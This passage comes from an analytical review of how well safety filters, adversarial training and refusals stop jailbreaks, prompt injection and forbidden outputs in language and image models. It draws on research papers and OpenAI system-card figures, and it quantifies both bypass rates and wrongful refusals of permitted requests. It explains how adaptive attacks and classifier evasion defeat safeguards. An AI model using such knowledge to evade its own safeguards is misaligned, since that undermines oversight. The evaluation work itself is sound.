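| Training and test | Llama-IT | Vicuna | Llama-2-chat |
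|---|---|---|---|
| No training, ordinary questions | 11.6% | 10.9% | 15.1% |
| Preference training, ordinary questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Preference training, optimised prompts | at most 3.5% | at most 3.5% | at most 3.5% |
| Adversarial training, new strings of the same kind | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training, adaptive attack | 8.7% | 0% | 7.7% |

Adversarial training made the attack require more search steps but did not prevent it. A developer who had stopped at the fourth row would have wrongly concluded that it solved the problem. For Llama-IT, the search took 100 steps on the original model, more than 500 after preference training and 2,300 after adversarial training. The attack on Llama-2-chat worked only when the researchers left out the model's usual chat formatting, which users of a hosted service normally cannot do.

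Defences that acted on the prompt did little better. The researchers added three of them to the preference-trained models: rewording the prompt, showing the model examples of refusals, and rejecting prompts that looked statistically unnatural. Rewording and the statistical check stopped nearly all the original optimised prompts. But when the attacker took the defence into account, the models avoided the word in only 0% to 37.5% of cases, depending on the model and the defence.

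### When the filter and the policy are the same thing

A program that searches the finished text for "purple" and withholds any match cannot fail, whatever the prompt, because the policy bans exactly what the search finds. Kim and colleagues point out that the same method works on many safety benchmarks. DecodingTrust, for example, counts a text as toxic if a public classifier called Perspective API scores it above 0.5. Five models had toxicity rates between 32% and 92.1% on this benchmark. When the researchers withheld every output that scored above 0.5, all five rates fell to zero, and the models did just as well as before on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

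This result is circular because the same classifier, Perspective API, was both the filter and the grader. The benchmark therefore cannot distinguish a good output filter from a perfect one. The filtered models may still have been harmful, since Perspective API makes mistakes and any toxic text it missed went uncounted.

Repeating the exercise with a worse definition did visible damage. The classifier that grades the HarmBench test set, when used to filter answers to SQuAD, rejected 64.3% of them, and the model's F1 score fell from 51.7 to 16.8. Enforcement was again perfect, so the damage came from the wrong definition.

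For a policy such as "no dangerous advice", the filter has to be a trained classifier, and an attacker can look for its mistakes too. Let $b$ be the rate at which an attacker gets the model to write forbidden text, and $R$ the share of that text that the filter catches. The bypass rate of the whole system is then

$$b\,(1 - R).$$

The string check catches every violation ($R = 1$), so the system is safe even if every attack on the model succeeds ($b$ = 100%). That guarantee disappears when the policy depends on meaning, although a filter may still add a great deal of protection. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of ordinary forbidden answers and an attack succeeds against the model 95% of the time. About 5% of attempts then get through. If the attacker can also make the model write in a style that the classifier recognises only half the time, 47.5% get through.

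Kim and colleagues argue that methods that fail on such a simple rule are unlikely to enforce a complicated one. That is plausible but does not strictly follow. The purple rule is hard on a trained model in one respect, because a single word can violate it, while useful instructions for a weapon must stay correct for many sentences, which gives the model many chances to stop. The rule is also arbitrary, and the researchers trained small models on fewer than 3,000 questions. Developers of large commercial models use far more data and computation. The experiment is strong evidence that good results on familiar attacks do little to predict results on new ones, but weaker evidence about how robust training can eventually make a model.

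The attacker in this experiment could read the model's weights but could not switch off the filter. Someone who had downloaded the whole system could switch it off, so *OPSD-Erase* (2026), a paper on image models, favours editing the weights of models that the developer intends to release.

### A narrow policy that needs judgment

In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the policy of never helping a user build a bomb, which is almost as narrow but which no word filter can enforce. An answer broke the rule only if it added correct, specific technical detail that was not in the request and the result would enable a middle-school student to build a lethal device.

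The researchers judged the answers themselves, and at least two had to agree on borderline cases. An automated grader would have created the same circularity as in DecodingTrust, because a developer could install the grader as a filter and get a perfect score. The researchers could not read every output, so they concentrated on those with many suspicious words. This means some of the bypass rates are lower bounds.

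The attacker could see the prompts of both the model and the classifier and query token probabilities, but had no access to the weights. Users of a hosted service usually have less access than this, though the attacker in the purple experiment had more.

Wang and colleagues counted a trained model as broken if any attack succeeded. Classifiers needed a different test because a developer can make them as strict as necessary. The researchers lowered each classifier's threshold until it blocked every successful jailbreak, and counted it as a failure if it would then refuse more than 5% of ordinary requests. For example, if the answer to one jailbreak had a harm score of 0.02, the classifier would have to block everything that scored 0.02 or more.

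| Defence | Known jailbreaks | Automated rewriting of requests | Indirect question | Text that misleads the classifier | Disruptive strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety training, seven models | only GPT-3.5 failed | six failed, at low rates | all failed | – | three of four failed |
| Adversarial training, three versions of GPT-3.5 | held | held | all failed | – | two failed |
| Llama Guard 2, two versions | held | failed | failed | failed | failed |
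| HarmBench output classifiers, two small models | held | held | failed | failed | failed |
| HarmBench output classifier using GPT-4o | held | held | held | failed | not tested |
| New transcript classifier using GPT-4o | failed | held | held | held | held |

Every defence failed in at least one case. Adversarial training showed the same pattern as in the purple experiment. The three versions trained on 3,725 attacks resisted all similar ones, but a differently worded question still worked in 10 to 60% of attempts.

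The researchers' own transcript classifier came closest to success. It reads the request and the answer together, reasons through a checklist and blocks the exchange if any item raises a concern or if its reasoning departs from the expected format. Against four kinds of attack, it needed to refuse only 0.12% of ordinary requests. But it missed one of 321 known jailbreaks, and because it has no adjustable threshold, the researchers had to record its refusal rate for that set as 100%. This scoring suits a policy that tolerates no failures, but it exaggerates the difference between this classifier and the others.

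The study favours the transcript classifier in two ways. The researchers improved its instructions after seeing attacks on it, including six that succeeded out of more than 3,000 attempts in a public challenge. They also used it to judge whether the automated attack on another classifier had produced something harmful, so the attack could not find answers that both classifiers missed.

The best classifiers used GPT-4o, while the adversarially trained models were versions of the weaker GPT-3.5, so some of filtering's advantage may have come from the stronger model. The two HarmBench classifiers built on small models failed three of the five tests, which supports this explanation.

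### Forbidding the text but keeping the facts

Copyright requires a more selective policy, because a model should not reproduce a protected news article but may repeat the facts in it. In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested eight ways to enforce such a policy on Llama-2-chat. They gave the model the beginning of an article and compared its continuation with the original. To check for side effects, they asked factual questions about the same articles and ran two tests of general ability.

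In one experiment, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version on news articles so that it memorised them, then tried eight methods of suppressing the copying. One was a written instruction to respect copyright, and another added random noise to the choice of tokens. A third, MemFree, blocks tokens that would complete a listed sequence. A fourth, R-CAD, looks up the protected passage and lowers the probability of the tokens that the passage makes more likely. The other four were forms of unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain texts.

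The win rate in the table is the chance that a method copies less than another randomly chosen method, averaged over eight similarity measures. The scores for facts come from questions about the protected articles.

| Method | Win rate against copying | Facts (F1) | General conversation (out of 10) | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 19.6% | 40.5 | 4.7 | 1.00 |
| Written instruction | 54.1% | 33.4 | 4.4 | 1.00 |
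| MemFree | 24.8% | 36.2 | 4.7 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7% | 40.5 | 4.7 | 0.53 |
| Random noise | 28.9% | 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.99 |
| Unlearning by preference training | 66.2% | 28.3 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| Unlearning by gradient difference | 64.1% | 16.9 | 1.5 | 1.00 |

The two forms of unlearning in the table suppressed copying best but harmed conversation most. R-CAD's score for facts fell from 40.5 to 5.7 when the researchers made it find the right passage for every factual question. Otherwise it appears only to slow generation, because it switches itself off when it finds no matching passage. MemFree preserves facts and enforces its rule exactly, but near-copies still get past it because the rule is, in the terms of the purple experiment, a poor definition of copying.

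The ranking also changed with the model. In a second experiment, the protected article was part of the prompt, as happens when a chatbot searches the web. On news articles, the written instruction had a higher win rate than MemFree with the 7-billion-weight model (59.1% versus 45.7%) but a much lower one with the 70-billion-weight model (28.4% versus 62.8%). A result from one small model is therefore a poor guide to choosing a method for a different model.

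Nobody attacked these systems, so the study measures only accidental copying. A win rate is also relative, so a method could beat most of the others and still copy far too much. Wei and colleagues found long copied passages despite the written instruction and MemFree. The comparison also didn't include a filter that checks the finished answer for near-copies, which could be the closest equivalent of the successful string check.

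### Filters and internal defences in image models

In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared six external filters with four settings of internal defences, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They also included their own method, SafeGuider. It uses a small classifier to decide whether a request is safe, based on the vector that the text encoder produces at the end of the prompt, which summarises the whole request. If the classifier judges the request unsafe, SafeGuider searches for words to remove until the vector scores as safe but still resembles the original, then generates a picture from the result.

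The headline figures in this study are not comparable because they count successful attacks differently. An attack on an external filter succeeds if the prompt or picture passes the filter. An attack on an internal defence succeeds only if a detector finds unsafe content in the picture. A prompt that passes a text filter may still produce a harmless picture, so counting every bypass as a success makes text filters look worse. SafeGuider's bypass rate covers only its classifier and leaves out flagged prompts that still produce explicit pictures after SafeGuider rewords them.

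A second measure, the same for every method, is the share of nudity in the unprotected model's pictures that the method removed. The table shows both measures for sexual prompts. P4D, like Ring-A-Bell, is a set of adversarial prompts.

| Method | Where it acts | Reported bypass rate, Ring-A-Bell | Nudity removed, I2P | Nudity removed, Ring-A-Bell | Nudity removed, P4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | Finished image | 7.4% | 81.0% | 73.4% | 78.7% |
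| ESD | Weights | 84.8% | 81.0% | 59.0% | 58.6% |
| SafeGen | Weights | 41.0% | 58.6% | 76.8% | 73.3% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | Denoising steps | 81.2% | 67.6% | 40.9% | 42.5% |
| SafeGuider | Prompt | about 0% | 83.3% | 81.7% | 82.6% |

SafeGuider does best by the common measure, but it still leaves about a sixth of the nudity, and SafeGen is only five percentage points behind it on Ring-A-Bell. The gap looks much wider by the reported bypass rate, which makes SafeGuider look nearly perfect and most internal defences look useless. The old safety checker roughly matches or beats the internal defences on two of the three sets, but only for sexual content. On Ring-A-Bell's other prompts, which are mainly violent, 93.6% got past it, compared with 16.1% for Safe Latent Diffusion's maximum setting. The checker's list of forbidden concepts doesn't include violence, so this difference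 comes from what the checker was defined to block and doesn't show whether filtering or guidance enforces a policy better.

Qi and colleagues also attacked SafeGuider with full knowledge of how it works, and at most 1.84% of attempts both passed its classifier and produced a harmful picture. They found that changing a prompt enough to pass the classifier tended to make the picture harmless. But they designed the attack themselves, so the result is weaker evidence than an outside test.

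*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison by researchers who were not promoting a defence, gives a less clear ranking. It tested nine internal defences on 14 kinds of risky content, using a grader that was told exactly which forbidden element to look for in each picture. Without a defence, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced copyrighted cartoon characters for 82.6% of the relevant prompts and political figures for 91.4%. SPEED, which edits the weights directly, cut the rate for political figures to 20.1% but left the rate for cartoon characters at 85.4%. TRCE, a fine-tuning method, reduced the rate for cartoon characters to 15.7%. The paper also tested five filters, none of which recognised the full range of risks. It did not put the filters and the internal defences through the same test, so its results cannot settle which approach is better.

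### Equal numbers of attempts on newer models

The most careful comparison of filters so far is *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026), which tested 15 defences and 19 kinds of attack on language models. Attacks of the same type got the same number of attempts. Giving one attack five attempts and another 80 would mostly have measured the effect of the extra attempts. When the researchers asked Vicuna, an open model from 2023, for harmful content without any disguise, it complied at least once with 58% of 100 harmful goals in five attempts, and with 98% in 80 attempts.

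The researchers measured how much each defence reduced the success of five strong attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. They also had an automated judge rate three newer models' answers to ordinary requests, to see how much each defence reduced usefulness.

| Defence | Where it acts | Average reduction in bypass rate | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Prompt | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Prompt | 70.1% | −6.7% |
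| Reminder to behave responsibly | Added to prompt | 18.1% | −6.7% |
| Optimised defensive text (RPO) | Added to prompt | 2.2% | −16.3% |
| WildGuard | Request and answer | 70.8% | −6.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Request and answer | 67.0% | −4.1% |

Separate classifiers did far better than instructions telling the model to behave. The two WildGuard rows are the cleanest comparison in this literature because they use the same classifier, attacks and models and differ only in the point of enforcement. Checking only the prompt stopped more attacks but did more damage than checking the whole exchange. It may have stopped more because many standard jailbreaks look suspicious in themselves. Luo and Han picked the attacks for their success against undefended models, so that advantage might not hold against an attacker who knew about the filter and disguised the prompt further.

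Combining filters helped, but less than it would have if they failed independently. One pair of prompt classifiers cut bypasses by 82.3%, and one pair of exchange classifiers cut them by 83.7%. With independent failures, using all four would leave about 2.9% of the original bypasses ($0.177 \times 0.163$), whereas 5.4% actually remained. This is a rough comparison of averages, but it suggests that the same attacks tend to get past both pairs.

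The researchers then tried three combinations on small models from 2026, using a mostly different set of 200 harmful goals. A false alarm is a refusal of one of 250 harmless prompts, none of which the models refused without the filters.

| Combination | GPT-5.4-mini: bypass reduction | False alarms | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: bypass reduction | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two prompt classifiers, a reminder and three exchange classifiers | 100% | 7.6% | 96.3% | 8.0% |
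| Two prompt classifiers and two exchange classifiers | 92.3% | 8.0% | 96.1% | 7.2% |
| Two smaller prompt classifiers | 90.4% | 1.2% | 84.8% | 1.2% |

These percentages are relative to what the model's own training already lets through. A drop from 2% to 1% counts as much as one from 100% to 50%, so a large reduction on a model that is already robust may prevent few harmful answers. The researchers left out the most advanced commercial models because the attacks almost never worked on them in trial runs, leaving too little to measure. They also left out safety training and steered decoding, so the study shows that filters add protection to a trained model, but not whether further training would achieve more for the same effort.

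Comparisons of training methods tend to come from researchers promoting their own method. *ASGuard* (2025) introduces a defence that adjusts a model's activations and compares it with several other defences on Llama 3.1. Among them, circuit breakers, which scramble the internal states behind harmful answers, cut the bypass rate for one targeted attack to 0%, but the model then refused so many harmless requests that it scored poorly overall.

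A September 2026 survey of jailbreaks in AI agents, also titled *SoK*, tested defences that act while a model runs, using nine attacks on Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The best defence depended on the model and the attack. The survey also found that a defence sometimes blocked the harmful final answer after the agent had already made an unsafe plan, stored harmful material in its memory or used a tool unsafely. A filter that reads only the finished answer would count as successful in such a case, even if the agent had already caused harm.

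## How often does forbidden output get through deployed systems?

Controlled comparisons mostly test one safeguard at a time, often on small or old models. Users of a commercial service face all its safeguards together, so the share of attempts that get past the whole system is more relevant. A developer can measure this share and record what each safeguard did. OpenAI has published such figures for its image generators since 2025.

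### Refusals on top of filters in GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) covers the image generator that the company added to ChatGPT in March 2025. The chat model could refuse to call the image generator, classifiers could block the prompt, and a reasoning monitor and other classifiers could block the finished picture. OpenAI tested the system once with only the prompt and image filters and once with the chat model's trained refusals as well, so the difference shows what those refusals added.

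OpenAI used three sets of requests. The first came from outside testers who tried to get around the safeguards by hand. The second consisted of conversations that OpenAI generated automatically to probe each part of its policy. The third consisted of text prompts meant to reflect real use.

| Test set | Forbidden output, filters only | Forbidden output, with refusals | Permitted requests refused, filters only | Permitted requests refused, with refusals |
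|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automatically generated | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic prompts | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the outside testers' conversations, refusals raised the share of safe outputs from 95.5% to 97.1%, removing about a third of the remaining violations, but cut the share of permitted requests that the system served from 94.1% to 85.6%. Per 1,000 requests of each kind, that is 16 fewer violations and 85 more unnecessary refusals. The tradeoff was worse on the automatically generated conversations, with 6 fewer violations and 69 more unnecessary refusals. On the realistic prompts, there were 3 fewer violations and 3 more unnecessary refusals.

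Refusals therefore blocked permitted requests most often on test sets full of suspicious-looking requests. OpenAI could also have stopped more forbidden pictures by making the filters stricter. A fair test of whether the refusals were worth it would compare them with filters strict enough to block the same number of permitted requests.

The system let the most through on the realistic prompts, even though these were meant to resemble normal use. OpenAI drew the prompts from its safety categories, so the 7.1% is probably a share of risky requests, not of all requests. The safeguards blocked very few permitted requests in this set. They may have intervened less often when a prompt did not look like an attack, which would reduce false alarms and increase misses.

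For erotic content, adding refusals to the filters reduced violations only slightly, from 2.9% to 2.1% on the outside testers' 364 conversations (a difference of about three conversations) and from 1.0% to 0.8% on 927 automatically generated ones.

OpenAI tolerated many more false alarms where it considered a miss especially serious. At launch, the system did not let users edit uploaded photographs of real-looking children, so a classifier had to decide whether each upload showed a child, an adult or no realistic person. It recognised 97% of 1,113 pictures of children, missing about 33, but only 77.6% of 919 pictures of adults. It must have labelled nearly all the other adults as children, because it almost always recognised when a picture showed a realistic person. OpenAI had tuned it to treat borderline cases as children.

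### Training and filters in ChatGPT Images 2.0

ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, has an instant mode and a thinking mode that reasons before generating an image. OpenAI trained the thinking mode with safe completions. In the company's tests with adversarial prompts, an AI grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. OpenAI then checked which violating images each safeguard would have caught.

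| Measure | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that violated policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Violations caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Violations caught by either check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Violations missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
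| Safe outcomes, share of all images | 99.1% | 99.2% |

OpenAI generated more images in thinking mode because the first run produced too few violations to measure the filters accurately.

Thinking mode produced 70% fewer violations per image, but the share that would have reached users was almost the same, at 0.8% compared with 0.9%. If the filters had caught 96.1% of its violations too, they would have missed about 18 images instead of 58.

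The most likely reason is that training and filters both handle the easy cases. A filter can easily catch a blatant request, but the model can also recognise it and draw something harmless, so the violations that remain are subtler. Recall fell most for the prompt check, which fits this explanation, since subtle violations would often come from innocent-sounding requests.

However, thinking mode differs in other ways that could also explain the drop. It can search the web and turn a basic prompt into a more elaborate picture, so forbidden content could enter after the prompt check. OpenAI's figures cannot separate these effects. Either way, a developer who adds safe completions to an existing filter should measure the filter again, because its recall may have changed.

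The final rates are too uncertain to show which mode is safer. Instant mode had 27 misses, which gives a 95% range of about 0.6% to 1.3% from random variation alone. The range for thinking mode is about 0.6% to 1.1%, but the true range should be somewhat wider because OpenAI ran the same prompts more than once.

The grader can also make the system look safer than it is. Both the grader and the monitor that checks finished images are AI models that apply OpenAI's policies, so they may miss the same violations, and the test counts any image that gets past both as safe. This is a milder form of the problem with using Perspective API as both filter and grader. The "safe" share also includes images that the filters blocked, so it doesn't measure how much permitted output they withheld.

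OpenAI asked its image generator for images, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances, and a bioweapons specialist found a few accurate enough to do so. The company therefore applied a biological safety policy to all inputs and outputs. It tested the monitor on 772 images of this kind and reported recall and precision comparable to those of its text systems, but did not give the figures.

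### Do the two checks miss the same images?

Two filters provide the most protection when they miss different things. If the prompt check and the image check failed independently, the expected number of images missed by both would be

$$\frac{m_{\text{image}} \times m_{\text{prompt}}}{V},$$

where $m_{\text{image}}$ and $m_{\text{prompt}}$ are the numbers each check missed and $V$ is the number of violating images. In instant mode, the image check missed 87 of the 685 violations and the prompt check missed 156. In thinking mode, they missed 107 and 242 of 464.

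| Images missed by both checks | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if failures were independent | 20 | 56 |
| Actual | 27 | 58 |
| Expected if failures overlapped completely | 87 | 107 |

Both results are close to what independent checks would produce. In instant mode, the excess of seven images is about two standard deviations, which is weak evidence that some images are hard for both checks. In thinking mode, the excess of two is well within random variation.

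Similarly, the prompt check did nearly as well on violations that the image check missed as on those that the image check caught. In instant mode, it caught 69% of the missed violations and 78% of the others. In thinking mode, the figures were 46% and 48%.

This result is better than Luo and Han's for combined text classifiers, which let through nearly twice as many attacks as expected if they failed independently. One possible reason is that OpenAI's two checks use different evidence, the request and the picture. A harmless-sounding request can produce an obviously forbidden picture, and a request may state the purpose of a picture that would be ambiguous on its own.

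Failures that are independent on a fixed set of prompts may not stay independent under attack. An attacker who has found wording that reliably gets past the prompt check only has to beat the image check. On the instant-mode test, 87 violations would then get through instead of 27, or 2.8% of all images. If the attacker could reliably get past the image check instead, 156 would get through, or 5.0%. The combined rate of 0.9% therefore applies to requests that nobody has adapted to get past either check.

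The result also concerns only the two filters. Their combined recall fell when OpenAI changed the generator, even though the filters were independent of each other. If an existing safeguard already handles the same cases, adding another can help much less than multiplying the failure rates would imply.

### Images 2.5 by kind of content

An overall rate can hide large differences between categories. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI tested two models, Sunburst and Flare, and reported how often adversarial prompts led to a safe picture, a blocked request or a forbidden picture. The table gives the results for Sunburst, with Images 2.0 for comparison. The third column is the number of blocked requests divided by the total number of blocked requests and forbidden pictures.

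| Category | Safe picture generated | Share of the rest that the filters stopped | Forbidden picture delivered | Images 2.0: forbidden picture delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 99.4% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 97.1% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 96.2% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 100% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 95.2% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
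| Political | 90.4% | 96.3% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 93.8% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 78.1% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
| Other, such as religious figures | 74.5% | 93.6% | 1.64% | 2.08% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 95.3% | 1.09% | 1.64% |

The third column may be slightly too high as a measure of recall, because the filters may have blocked some requests that would have produced a harmless picture.

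The same system enforced its policies on sexual content and wrongdoing very differently. When asked for sexual images, the generator produced a safe picture only about a tenth of the time, but the filters blocked nearly all the rest. When asked for images that could assist wrongdoing, it produced a safe picture 87% of the time, but the filters blocked only 78% of the rest. Users would therefore have received a forbidden picture more than five times as often for wrongdoing as for sexual content. This may be because nudity is visible in a picture, while a picture that helps someone commit a crime may look ordinary.

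Sunburst's overall rate was 1.09%, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0, but the difference is not statistically significant. Neither is the difference in delivered violations for any single category. OpenAI used a paired test, which compares the two models on the same prompts and counts only those where their outcomes differed. Because there were so few forbidden pictures, too few prompts had different outcomes to rule out chance.

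Some of the categories are also small. The extremism percentages are all consistent with a set of 39 prompts, which would make the 2.56% for Images 2.0 one picture. A system that failed 7% of the time would still have no failures on 39 prompts about once in 17 tries, so the zero for Sunburst is weak evidence of a low rate.

Flare drew a safe picture for 79.4% of prompts, slightly more often than Sunburst, but 1.41% of its prompts still led to a forbidden picture that the filters missed. Of the prompts that did not produce a safe picture, the filters stopped about 93% for Flare and 95% for Sunburst. The difference is small, but as in the thinking-mode result, fewer violations from the generator came with a lower catch rate for the filters.

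The two system cards also report different rates of forbidden output for Images 2.0, with 0.9% of images in the April card and 1.64% in the later one. If OpenAI used the same 3,112 prompts both times, which would be consistent with the rounded percentages, the number of forbidden images rose from 27 to 51 for the same product. Generating new images from the same prompts, changing the safeguards or changing the grading could each explain part of the increase. OpenAI warns that its automated labels may contain errors and that the results apply only to the configurations it tested.

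This discrepancy makes it unwise to treat the cards' figures of 2.9% for GPT-4o and 1.09% for Images 2.5 as a trend. Comparisons within one card are safer because they use the same prompts and grader.

### Text models

Rates for text are harder to interpret because OpenAI runs its published tests of disallowed content and jailbreaks without the production filters. The tests measure what gets past the model's training, and the filters would stop some of that before it reached a user. In a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, so at most 8.5% got past its training. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so at most 41% got past its training.

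Multiplying such a figure by a filter's miss rate from another test doesn't give a reliable rate for the whole system. GPT-5.6's monitors missed 19.4% of the cybersecurity cases in a fixed set, and 19.4% of 41% is about 8%. But the two sets contain different requests, and the thinking-mode result suggests that filters may do worse on whatever gets past the model's training. The true rate could be well above or below 8%.

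OpenAI builds its regular benchmark of disallowed content from difficult conversations in real use, including some where its existing models did not respond ideally. This makes progress easier to measure, but readers can infer almost nothing about ordinary use from the failure rate. A model that failed once in a million conversations could still fail often on a set made up of such failures.

Grading errors can inflate failure counts. OpenAI traced one of GPT-5.5's scores to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. The company's policies permit such translations, so the model was right to comply.

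Tests with determined attackers use different units again, such as the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found. Testers found one in Anthropic's newest classifiers, but other attempts may also have obtained forbidden output, because the count leaves out attacks that obtained just one or two answers.

A rate per attempt is also a poor measure of the danger from a universal jailbreak. Finding one may take thousands of attempts, but once someone publishes it, others can succeed on the first try until the developer fixes the gap. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor to search automatically for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6, but the UK AI Security Institute still found some.

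Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, measured how the success of prompt injection depends on the number of attempts. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material such as a web page to make an AI agent do something harmful. The problem is more one of forbidden actions than forbidden text, but the statistics are similar. OpenAI reports that Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its competitions and estimated an 8.5% chance, averaged over the scenarios, that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0%.

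Those figures are compatible with very different rates for a single attempt. If all scenarios were equally vulnerable and each attempt were independent, Astra's 8.5% would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt. If a few scenarios failed every time and the rest never did, the rate per attempt would also be 8.5%. Limiting repeated attempts would help a great deal in the first case but not at all in the second.

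### From difficult prompts to ordinary traffic

Before releasing a text model, OpenAI estimates how often it will violate policy in normal use. It takes past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, removes the final reply from each, and has the new model write another. An automated grader then labels the new replies. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. It forecast about 70 per 100,000 for disallowed sexual content, up from 50 for GPT-5.5, and about 20 for disallowed responses about mental health, down from 30.

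OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with the model's actual conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2. At that error, a forecast of 8.6 would mean a true rate of about 7 to 10. Errors were larger for rarer violations.

The forecast rates are low partly because most people never ask for forbidden material. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed to refuse 41% of requests in the set of cybersecurity jailbreaks. Both results can be correct because the forecasts cover random replies in ordinary use, while the jailbreaks were designed to defeat the model.

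These forecasts cover the model without its filters, so the rates after filtering should be lower. They also leave out conversations with images and those of users who do not let OpenAI use their data. Every user message in the simulation was a response to the older model, so the simulation cannot show how attackers would adapt to the new one, for example with a jailbreak that spread after the release.

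The 40% increase in sexual content is also less certain than it sounds, because OpenAI used a significance level of 0.1 and did not adjust for testing several categories. At that level, testing ten categories in which nothing had changed would produce about one apparent change by chance, on average.

The amount a filter blocks is an even less direct measure of how much gets through. OpenAI says that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. The increase could mean that fewer attacks get through, but it could also mean that the safeguards are stricter with harmless users. OpenAI acknowledges that they can interfere with legitimate work, and it lets users retry blocked prompts on less capable models.

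Estimating how many forbidden images get through requires knowing what share of requests resemble the adversarial test prompts. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products. If one request in 1,000 were like the test prompts and Sunburst's rate of 1.09% applied, about 44,000 forbidden images would get through each week. If only one request in 100,000 were like them, the total would be about 440. Uncertainty about what users ask for therefore affects the estimate far more than the difference between the measured rates of any two recent generators.

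### Why outside tests give different rates

Outsiders can look for failures that a developer's test set does not contain. For example, Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) reports that it was possible to get around OpenAI's guardrails and obtain sexualised images of real and fictitious people.

A successful attack shows that a gap exists, but it does not give a bypass rate unless the testers also report how many attempts they made and how they chose them. A developer can therefore correctly report a 1% bypass rate for a system that an outsider has broken. The developer may have sent each of several thousand prompts once, while the outsider may have kept rewording a single request until it worked.

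Outsiders may also define forbidden output differently from the developer. OpenAI tried to prevent its DALL·E models from generating any image of a public figure. With GPT-4o, it started allowing images of adult public figures who had not opted out, partly to permit satire and educational uses. It still forbade some kinds of image, such as erotic ones. An ordinary picture of a president would have counted as a failure under the old policy but no longer does.

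Suppose a group asks an image service for 200 political pictures that the group considers deceptive, and the service produces 60. The group could fairly report a rate of 30%. But if the service's policy permits 50 of those 60, enforcement failed in only 10 cases, or 5%. The other 50 show what the policy allows, and better filters would not remove them. If the group also reworded each refused request several times, the 5% would measure how often a persistent user succeeds, not how often a single request does.

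Outsiders cannot calculate a filter's recall, because they never receive the images it withholds. When they receive a harmless picture, they cannot tell whether it is a safe completion or the generator misunderstood the prompt. Developers can grade the withheld images and record which safeguard acted, but they also choose the prompts, interpret the policy and select the grader.

Developers can change their filters at any time without releasing a new generator, so an outside test and a system card may describe different safeguards under the same product name. Tests of single prompts also leave out penalties for repeated misuse. OpenAI, for example, uses automated and human review to look for patterns of biological misuse and suspends some of the accounts it finds. A determined attacker may therefore lose access before making as many attempts as an authorized tester could.

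## How often are permitted requests blocked?

Almost all requests to commercial models comply with the policy, so even an accurate filter can block far more permitted requests than forbidden ones. Suppose 100 of a million requests violate the policy. A filter that blocks 95% of the violations and 0.1% of the permitted requests would block 95 forbidden requests and about 1,000 permitted ones, so only about 9% of its blocks would be correct.

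Write $\pi$ for the share of requests that violate the policy, $R$ for the filter's recall and $f$ for its false-positive rate, the share of permitted requests that it flags. Its precision is

$$P = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) f}.$$

On a test set in which half the requests violate the policy, the same filter would have a precision of 99.9%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would not expect the complaints after launch. For half of its blocks on the million requests to be correct, the filter could flag only about one permitted request in 10,500.

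Low precision can still be acceptable. This filter blocks between ten and eleven permitted requests for each violation it catches, which is worthwhile if a violation does more than eleven times as much harm as a wrongful block. Instructions for spreading a pathogen surely do that much harm, but a swear word probably doesn't.

### What a second check or a softer response changes

A cascade can remove many of the false alarms. Its first classifier uses little compute and screens every request, and a second, more accurate classifier checks only the requests that the first one flags. Suppose the first catches 99 of the 100 violations and flags 1% of the permitted requests, or about 10,000. If the second confirms 96% of those violations and clears 99% of the false alarms, the system catches 95 violations and blocks about 100 permitted requests. About half of its blocks are correct, and the second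 classifier examines only about 1% of the traffic. However, requests that mislead one classifier often mislead another. If the second cleared only 90% of the false alarms, the system would block about 1,000 permitted requests, as many as the single filter.

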